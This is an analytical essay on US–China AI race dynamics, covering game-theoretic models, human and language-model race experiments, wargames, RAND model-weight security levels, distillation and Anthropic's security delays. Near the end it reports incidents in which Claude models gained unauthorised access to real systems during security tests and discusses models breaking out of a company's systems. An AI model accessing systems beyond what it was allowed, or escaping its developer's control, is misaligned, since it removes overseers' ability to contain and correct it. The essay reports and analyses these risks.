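In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are speeding up even though their leaders acknowledge that AGI could be catastrophic. Tan reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by treating deployment as an option, meaning an investment that its owner can make now or later. When an investment can't be undone, uncertainty usually makes it worth waiting.

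Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first, provided there is no disaster, and nothing to the other. Deploying it reduces the first state's payoff by 10 and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that reduces each state's payoff by 200. The first state's expected payoff is 50 − 100 − 10, or −60. The other state doesn't lose the 10, but it faces the same risk of disaster, so its expected payoff is −100. Each state would therefore rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even though it expects a loss either way.

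Going first would still be better if the disaster were worse. If the disaster cost each state 2,000, the payoff would be −960 for going first and −1,000 otherwise, a difference of 40. The expected harm is the same either way, so it cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy despite an expected loss.

Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that a warning shot would slow the race even without government action, because evidence of a higher hazard would move firms towards pacing.

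Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about what a player gets by waiting. Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway, so the choice is between going first and going second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting can persuade the rival to wait too. If a state in Tan's example expected its rival to wait, it would get 0 by waiting and −60 by deploying, so neither state would want to deploy. If the prize grew above 220, deploying would be profitable even against a rival that waited, and each state would want to deploy just before the other. Tan's argument is therefore strongest near the end of a race for a decisive prize.

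Overconfidence makes the problem worse. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe, but its rival's has only a 40% chance. The advantage of going first rises from 40 to 60 if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and to 240 if the loss would be 2,000. Among developers who trust themselves more than their rivals, those most afraid of disaster therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

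Tan proposes several ways to change the payoffs, such as splitting the prize equally, which would remove the reason to go first. Making whichever state or company goes first liable for a disaster would also help, but the liability would have to be enormous. Tan's formula for the minimum liability gives zero when the winner takes everything, which contradicts the paper's thresholds. Those thresholds imply a liability as large as the shared loss, which no company could pay.

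Verification could also help by showing a state that its rival is still far from deploying. But Tan expects that if it showed the rival was about to succeed, the follower might deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat. This resembles the gambling follower in Stafford's model.

### When caution spreads

Players in evolutionary models don't need to calculate any of this, because they try a strategy and tend to copy others who earn more. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to study developers who either take precautions or skip them. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast, but each has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its own earnings.

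The payoffs are simple if the race is short and the final prize is far larger than any income along the way. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains that in such a race, two safe developers split the prize, while an unsafe developer wins all of it against a safe one. The table gives each player's average share of the prize per round of work.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
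|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | *s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*)/2 |

Developers do better if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe when 1/2 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*)/2, which means *p* must be above 1 − 1/*s*. But in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, safe behaviour earns more only if its payoffs against a safe rival and an unsafe one add up to more than those of unsafe behaviour, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

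If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all developers would be better off if everyone took precautions, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Below 33%, Han and colleagues argue that enforcing safety would leave developers worse off. They find the same thresholds when developers share the setbacks, but the calculation still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

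They also include developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, adding these developers doesn't change the thresholds, because an unsafe rival gains a decisive lead before they can respond. In a long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize, and safe and copying developers can displace unsafe ones. Restraint without an agreement depends on having enough time to respond, and hidden progress undermines it in Fudenberg and Koh's model for the same reason.

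### How people and language models play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited people online to play a version of this race in pairs, as rival companies. They analysed the choices of 338 participants.

In each round, safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, whatever the other company did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, far more than it could usually earn along the way. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

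Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, at its main setting, predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. Participants instead chose unsafe development in 56% of the first five rounds on average, and about as often at 90% risk as at 60%. The estimates suggest somewhat more unsafe play at 10%, although one caption in the paper states the reverse. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

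The clearest pattern was imitation. An unsafe move by the opponent roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. This supports the assumption that players respond to each other, and means both caution and recklessness can spread.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. The effect is barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another, and the researchers planned neither before collecting the data. Players also chose their own moves, so these patterns can't prove causation.

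*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with seven language models at the same three levels of risk. The table shows how often each model played unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

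Similar averages can come from different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, while human players varied much more within each group. Instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. Telling a model to play as a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

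Some models may make errors about how the game works. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the table, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between those models comes from confusion rather than strategy.

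*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety in AI models' choices across 1,535 one-off dilemmas, including one in which two states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The 15 models tested, most of them now outdated, failed to choose the best action for the group 39% of the time. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. A government that asked an AI system whether to race could get opposite advice depending on which system it used and how it phrased the question.

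These experiments can test whether a mechanism such as imitation appears when people or models face a theory's payoffs, but not how often governments would behave that way. The human players risked small sums, and a setback hurt only the player who had it. Governments would face a shared disaster, could talk to each other, and would decide through officials who disagree.

### What happens in wargames

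Wargames include more of this politics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the United States, China and leading AI companies. The sessions ran between 2020 and 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours.

Good outcomes in the game almost always required coordination, but companies usually raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players generally split into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Cooperation usually came only after governments took charge, for example through nationalisation or partnerships with companies. Even then, players struggled to trust each other, and deception was common.

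The wargame's outcome is much bleaker than Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where firms can pace themselves simply by watching each other. The players faced several problems that the model leaves out, including hidden plans, armies and the lack of a clear safety threshold that everyone could see. But the rules also favoured a race, because the designers built the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. The designers also wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks.

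The evidence also comes from a narrow group of people. The three people who ran the sessions had helped to design the game. They wrote the paper from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players came from universities, think tanks, training courses and AI companies, and many already worried about AI risk. The paper lists no group of government officials, although it describes three groups only as "other".

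A wargame like this can reveal moves that a simple model misses, such as an attack by the losing side. But it can't show how likely a real government would be to make those moves, because players don't suffer the consequences of a war they start in the game.

Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across all the sessions. Players who wanted to win saw it as an obvious way to catch up, but whether a theft succeeded depended on the game's rules rather than on how well real companies protect their models.

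## How well are model weights protected, and what does better protection cost?

The leading US AI companies can probably keep ordinary criminals away from their model weights, but not the intelligence agencies of the most capable states, according to security assessments reported by the *Financial Times* in December 2026. The assessments use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), for which RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies.

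### The five security levels

The study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could obtain weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- gaining significant access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
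- human intelligence, which means working through people such as employees

A company with flawless software could still have its model weights stolen through its buildings, suppliers or staff. An attacker needs only one way in, so the weakest defence matters most.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by the size of the operation they can mount. A system at a given security level would probably stop one class of attacker and every class below it.

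| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Capable states, in routine operations | 100 experts, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

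The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. States also have advantages that money can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

A state would rarely spend $1 billion to steal something it could build for less. In 2024, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The best models now cost billions of dollars to develop, so even a $1 billion theft could cost a state less than building its own.

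The levels are informed estimates, not test results. RAND averaged the experts' opinions on which attackers could use which vectors, but most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some disagreed strongly.

Model weights are easier to protect than most secrets for two reasons. Few people need to copy them, because staff and customers can use a model through an interface without access to the weights. The files are also very large. If a data centre limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying out a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 18 days, which would give defenders time to notice.

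### Why insights are harder to contain

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights in July 2026. They identify 44 attack vectors and define five levels of protection against the same five classes of attacker. The new levels build on the old ones, because a company that loses its weights may also reveal some of the techniques it used to create them.

Limits on outgoing traffic do little to protect an idea that someone can explain in a short conversation. The experts in the study rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can also reveal an idea by accident, in a conference talk or over dinner.

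About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a follower that obtained a year of algorithmic insights could get almost three times as much out of the same chips.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, meaning each person learns only what their own work requires. This reduces what any one employee can leak, but it makes research harder because people can't build on ideas they haven't heard.

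A company can protect different assets at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level four and its insights at level two because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. That choice could leave the insights exposed to a follower with good engineers and few chips, for whom they would be more useful than the weights.

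### Where the companies stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or slightly below it, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by the *Financial Times*, whose account is summarised in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not independently verify the report.

ynet quoted Brianna Rosen, a former senior official at the US National Security Council, as saying that neither company fully meets SL3, and that SL3 is itself well below what defence against a state like China requires. A company below SL3 might struggle to stop even a criminal group or a dishonest employee.

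In the replies ProtoThema reported, neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter that requires government and industry to work together. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

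Defences against state theft of model weights seem to have changed little in a year. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a 2025 report that found neither data centres nor AI companies secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights.

No one has publicly confirmed that a state has done so. The *Financial Times* presented no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, as ynet pointed out. However, RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model by early 2024, and arguably two, citing language models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

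The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a skilled intelligence agency tries to leave no trace and a victim may have reasons to keep quiet. According to CNN, Google's security researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code.

An incident at Anthropic also shows that unauthorised access can last for weeks before a company learns of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a few contractors at data-labelling firms gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic found out from an outside tip in April 2026 and ended the access the same day. The contractors took no weights, but they were far less capable than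 a foreign intelligence agency.

### Copying a model without touching its weights

In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies alleged that these companies had sent millions of requests to American models since late 2024 and collected billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The companies allegedly used unofficial resellers to get around regional restrictions and hide where the requests came from. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

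US officials and companies had made similar accusations earlier in the year. In April, the White House official Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic had also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach in ordinary use, so a single account might not look suspicious.

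China rejected the September accusations. Its embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on the country's progress in AI, CNN reported. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed that progress to self-reliance and scientific strength, and called for more cooperation between the two countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounts to intellectual property theft.

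American companies can see who queries their models and how often, but it is harder to know how much the answers helped a Chinese company. The US agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. The Institute for Progress gave a more modest estimate, that distillation roughly halves the US lead. In July, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quoted Amodei's argument that distillation can bring China within a few months of the US frontier but not level with it.

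Even SL5 wouldn't stop distillation. RAND's 2024 study assumes that companies will keep offering their models online, and it doesn't cover the misuse of legitimate access.

Companies therefore have to defend the product as well as the weights. The agencies advise them to verify customers' identities, look for accounts that run nonstop, and share warning signs with one another. They also suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers, or switching them to a weaker model, without telling them. A customer who is wrongly suspected will then get worse service without knowing it. Adding random noise to answers also makes distillation harder, but it can make the model less accurate for everyone.

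The surest way to prevent distillation is to keep a model in-house, but this can shrink the developer's lead. Amodei said that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Keeping a model in-house also makes its weights a more attractive target for theft, because rivals can't query the model to distill it. Stealing the weights could give a rival a model that hasn't been released, rather than an imperfect copy of one already on sale.

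### What Anthropic has paid

In Armstrong's model, precautions slow a developer down, and security does the same when it takes time and staff away from building a better AI model. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 give some idea of how large that slowdown is.

Early in April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using large numbers of autonomous AI agents, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what it did next:

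- It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.
- It moved some researchers from training new models to safeguards and security.
- Its product teams paused most new features.

Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. By then Anthropic had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Measures like these inconvenience researchers, who must arrange access they used to have automatically.

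The direct cost was probably small. Even at $1 million a year each, 150 engineers would cost less than $40 million for three months, while Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. The greater loss was whatever those engineers and researchers would otherwise have built.

Anthropic also lost time by moving the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards the AI legislation it proposes.

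Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. These restricted environments should help protect algorithmic insights as well as weights.

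A six-week delay equals about 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. A delay also sacrifices more progress as AI development speeds up. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay sacrifices as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year before.

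These figures probably overstate the loss, because a delay to pretraining doesn't stop all other work on models. They also cover both security and alignment, and Anthropic hasn't said how much of the delay each required.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay, because only Anthropic knew the original starting date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is finished. But it also cites evidence that the delay is real. In a share prospectus filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights better. A false statement in the prospectus could have brought legal trouble. If this was the same delay, security may account for much of it.

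Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although a major index provider added the company to its indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

### What levels four and five would take

Anthropic told the *Financial Times* about the delay, the staff moves and the restricted clusters in response to the report that it was at about SL3. The assessments may not reflect all of this work. Still, a company can evidently put a great deal of effort into security without becoming safe from a capable state.

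It is easier to describe what the higher levels require than to estimate what they would cost. On the scale for insights, levels one and two are mostly good practice that many companies already follow. Level three adds formal rules for classifying data, programmes to detect insider threats, separate networks and checks on suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI companies could probably begin all of this now.

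At levels four and five, researchers might have to work in isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, pass government-standard background checks, and accept limits on their travel and communication. Companies may need government help to do some of this. Experts who spoke to the *Financial Times* also wanted closer cooperation with the US government, which has classified intelligence about what foreign agencies can do.

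A permanent restriction could set a company back further than a single delay would. If compartmentalisation slowed a company's research by 10%, the company would lose more than five weeks of progress every year, and the first year's loss alone would be almost as long as Anthropic's delay. A six-month lead over a rival that didn't slow down would disappear in about five years.

Protecting only the weights at these levels should interfere less with work, because a company can lock down a few servers without restricting every conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more with productivity when a company protects its insights. A company that wanted the most protection for the least delay could therefore start with its weights and accept that some of its insights will leak.

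Spending more can't remove all of the delay, either. War on the Rocks (2025) argued that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. The report that TIME described warned that China makes most of the world's generators, transformers and other critical data centre components, and could delay shipments if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. A company that wants SL5 in a few years may therefore have to start building before it knows whether SL5 will be necessary.

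### Does AI help attackers or defenders?

RAND defines its levels by what attackers can do, so a company that doesn't change its defences will fall to a lower level as attackers improve. AI is helping attackers improve. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) concludes that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual hackers.

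If ten criminals with AI agents can do the work of 100 experts, a company at SL3 could face an SL4 operation from a group it could previously stop. The criminals would still lack a state's legal cover, spies and power over suppliers. Anthropic's evidence comes from operations it detected and disrupted, so it doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed elsewhere.

Defenders are using AI too. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Mathur reported, and is using Claude to help replace outside software with its own. Fixing that many issues doesn't show that the company is secure, because the remaining flaws could be more serious. Amodei said that AI is uncovering flaws on a similar scale across the industry, which suggests that companies slower to look for them still have many to fix.

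A leading developer has an advantage over most attackers because it can examine its own code with its best models before anyone else can use them. Anthropic plans to increase that advantage slightly by waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using the model for research to make future models more capable. During that time, it may use the model for security work once it has cleared the model for internal use.

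The same models can also create new risks inside a company. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had deliberately turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and an outside tester had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic now counts both theft by outsiders and its own models breaking out of its systems as risks it must defend against.

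AI probably helps defenders most with software, where a company can find and fix a flaw before an attacker uses it. It helps less with vetting employees, replacing suppliers and constructing secure buildings, which account for much of the difference between SL3 and SL5. Smaller developers without early access to the strongest models get less of this help, even though some of them face the same attackers.

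## Does making theft harder calm a race or intensify it?

Making theft harder can calm a race or intensify it, depending mostly on when the theft would have happened. If a rival would have stolen the leader's work during the race, preventing the theft protects the lead and gives the leader more time for safety. If the rival would have stolen the winning model afterwards, preventing the theft makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so both sides have more reason to cut corners on safety.

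### Why a secure lead could calm a race

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a US lead over China of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one to two months would leave none.

Aschenbrenner's worst case is a theft just before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If China stole a model that could automate AI research, it could use the copy to do its own research, and the US lead would vanish even if it had been large. Both countries might then skip precautions, because being even a few months ahead could bring a decisive military advantage.

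Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they give a reason to value spare time. If AI development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it, so they make less progress on safety at every level of capability. Amodei likewise believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

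*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the spies who stole American atomic bomb designs, argues that spying tends to shorten the leader's lead and increase enmity between rivals. Both changes reduce safety in Armstrong's formula, *s* = *D*/*e*, where *s* is the level of safety the leader can sustain, *D* is its lead and *e* is enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4. If spying halves the lead and raises enmity to 0.75, it falls to about 0.13. Someone who cares only about safety, and not about who wins, might therefore oppose spying. But the study also warns that secrecy can make AI systems more opaque, and that heavy countermeasures against spying could drive scientists out of the more careful projects.

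### Why a secure prize could intensify it

The forum writer Jordan imagines a world in which nobody can steal a trained model. The first company or country to build AGI could then dominate everyone else, so all of them would have a huge incentive to invest and race. If theft were easy, a developer couldn't keep the benefits to itself, and only a philanthropist would pay to build AGI. The real world lies between these extremes, and Jordan suggests that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive.

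Patents affect inventors in a similar way. A patent stops others from copying an invention, which makes it more valuable to come first. Economists have modeled the resulting races since the 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* builds on their work.

Security also makes losing worse, because the loser can no longer catch up by stealing the winner's model. In Tan's example, where the first state to deploy AGI got the whole prize of 100, going first was better than going second by 40. If the loser had a 50% chance of stealing the system and taking half its value, the winner would get 75 on average and the loser 25, and the advantage of going first would fall to 15. If theft succeeded more than 80% of the time, neither state would want to go first.

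The same change can determine whether mutual restraint is possible. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint is possible only if governments think losing control is bad enough relative to how good a safe victory would be. Giving the loser 30% of the value of winning lowers the required ratio from about 1.6 to 0.8. Two governments that put the ratio at 1.2 could therefore agree to pause if the loser expected that share, but would race if better security took it away.

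### When would the theft have happened?

Armstrong's model can show how these two effects combine. The example below is an original illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. With no theft, the leader can sustain a safety level of 0.2. If the follower steals enough during the race to cut the lead to 0.1, safety also falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 90%. Because of this lead effect, preventing the theft makes the race safer.

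Now suppose nobody steals during the race, but the loser has a 50% chance of stealing the winner's AI afterwards. If the theft succeeds, the two sides share the prize equally. A safe victory is then worth 0.75 on average, because the winner gets 1 if the theft fails and 0.5 if it succeeds. Losing to a safe winner is worth 0.25 on average, because the loser gets either 0 or 0.5.

If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower gets 0.25*s* by letting it win and about 0.75(*s* − *D*) by overtaking it. The leader can raise its safety until the two are equal:

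0.75(*s* − *D*) = 0.25*s*, which simplifies to *s* = 1.5*D*.

A follower that may steal a share of the prize after losing the race is more willing to lose. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then sustain a safety level of 0.3. Preventing the theft would reduce that level to 0.2 through the prize effect.

The table shows the leader's safety level in each combination.

| | Loser has a 50% chance of stealing the AI afterwards | Loser can't steal the AI afterwards |
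|---|---|---|
| Theft during the race halves the lead | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| No theft during the race | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Here, complete protection is better than none, because it raises safety from 0.15 to 0.20. Safety is lowest, at 0.10, if the leader improves its security only after theft has halved its lead, because the race is then closer and the winner will keep the whole prize. Security is therefore more likely to calm a race if the leader has it early.

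Complete protection against theft isn't always better than none. With a 50% chance of later theft, it raises safety only if theft during the race would shrink the leader's lead by more than a third. That threshold falls to 11% if the chance of later theft is 20%, and rises to 67% if the chance is 80%.

The prize effect may be small in a race to superintelligence, because the winner could use its AI to stop the loser from stealing the system. The loser would then have little hope of a share, however strong or weak the winner's security had been before. In a commercial race with no clear end, a single theft can have both effects. It reduces what the leader earns from its current model and brings the follower closer to building the next one.

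The leader could also get the benefit of a shared prize without any theft, by protecting its AI and promising the loser a quarter of the prize. In the example, this would make the leader better off too, with an expected payoff of 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.225, compared with 0.2 if it kept everything. Bova and colleagues, who propose that winners donate part of their profits, suggest that such a promise should take effect only once every competitor has made it. Rivals would be hard to convince, since the winner may be too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise.

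The example leaves out several things that could change the result:

- A thief might remove the stolen AI's safeguards, so theft after the race could cause a disaster of its own.
- Security slows the leader down. If it costs half the lead, it does as much harm to safety as the theft during the race.
- Luck can decide who wins, which makes a small lead less important.
- A larger prize attracts more investment and perhaps more competitors, while the example has two teams with fixed capabilities.
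- The follower may misjudge its chances. It will hold back only if it believes that it could steal the AI later.
- A follower that can't steal has other options, such as distillation or sabotage.

### How long would a follower need to catch up?

A six-month lead may give the leader more than six months to spare. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the flow of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion includes theft and legal ways of learning from the leader. It slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn.

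In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds *a* to its capability each month, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap. If the gap is *G*, the follower's speed is *a* + *δG*. When the leader stops, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

For example, suppose a leader stops when the follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. At its initial speed, the follower would catch up in six months. But it slows as the gap narrows, so 31% of the gap remains after six months. Closing the rest takes about six more months, and by the end the follower is moving at a fifth of its initial speed.

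Gan's full model adds growing computing power and AI that speeds up AI research. It starts when the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, the leader needs another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Gan took these three figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, and worked out that diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress.

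The table shows what happens if policy slows the follower. The risk is the chance that either country causes a catastrophe when the leader pauses but continues its safety research.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk if the leader pauses for 12 months | Risk if the leader pauses for as long as it can stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
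| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion is halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

Gan represents better security for algorithms by halving diffusion, and limits on chips by the other two changes. Halving diffusion lowers the risk by 11 percentage points, but only about four of those come directly from slowing the follower. The other seven depend on the leader using the extra time to pause longer.

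These figures describe a scenario and don't estimate the real risk. Gan assumed most of the inputs, and the model leaves out the cost of security. The diffusion share is especially uncertain because nobody has measured it directly. In the simple version of the model, with a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, while an eight-month lead implies 58%.

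Gan's main scenario seems to give the leader too much spare time, given estimates of China's computing power. In that scenario, the follower's own research is only as fast as it would be with less than 2% of the leader's computing power, but 80,000 Hours estimates that China has about 6%. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so 6% would give China about a quarter of the US research speed.

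Gan also calculates a similar case, in which the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed. Diffusion then supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower catches up in 9.1 months. Security would also delay the follower less in this case. In the main scenario, cutting either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In this case, the same formula gives about 0.3 months for diffusion and 0.6 for the follower's own research. Limits on chips might therefore do more than security to preserve a lead.

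ChinaTalk reaches a similar view of how much China depends on the United States. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow US companies so closely, which is within the one-to-two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted. But ChinaTalk compares the followers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader, and theft is only one way for companies to benefit from a leader's work.

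Two of Gan's assumptions matter more than the exact numbers. Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends when one reaches the final milestone, perhaps because the winner stops the other's project. If each country instead remains dangerous until it reaches the milestone itself, the risk is 99% when both race and still 94% when the leader pauses for 12 months. Gan also assumes that the follower's research programme is fixed, so the follower can't respond to better security by taking more risks. The results therefore include the lead effect but not the prize effect.

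### Can a project keep its lead if spies can get in?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a US project to build superintelligence faces a dilemma. If rivals can spy on it, they may keep pace, and the project won't produce the lead that was supposed to justify it. If rivals can't spy on it, they may attack it before it succeeds.

They think perfect security is impossible, because employees make mistakes, take bribes, give in to threats and sometimes sympathise with the other side. Very strict security also has drawbacks. Constant surveillance could discourage talented people from joining the project, and concentrating the work in a few places would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

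Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite the risk of theft as a reason not to race. They doubt that AI companies will soon reach SL4 or SL5, the security levels designed to stop capable states. If rivals can catch up by stealing weights, no country is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the others, so countries have less to gain from racing. They add that a thief must also be good at running and improving the stolen model.

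The evidence so far suggests that a project can keep some of its lead despite imperfect security. OpenAI and Anthropic are at about SL3 or slightly below, but the United States still seems to be six to nine months ahead of China. Gan's model helps explain this. A follower that gets most of its progress from the leader slows down as it catches up, so steady leaks can shorten a lead without ending it.

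Unlike a steady leak, stealing weights can close the whole gap to the leader's current model at once. A leader with more chips could pull ahead again, but perhaps not in time if the theft happened just before AI began to improve itself rapidly. The fact that a country has stayed ahead despite leaks is therefore weak evidence that it could do so after a theft at that point.

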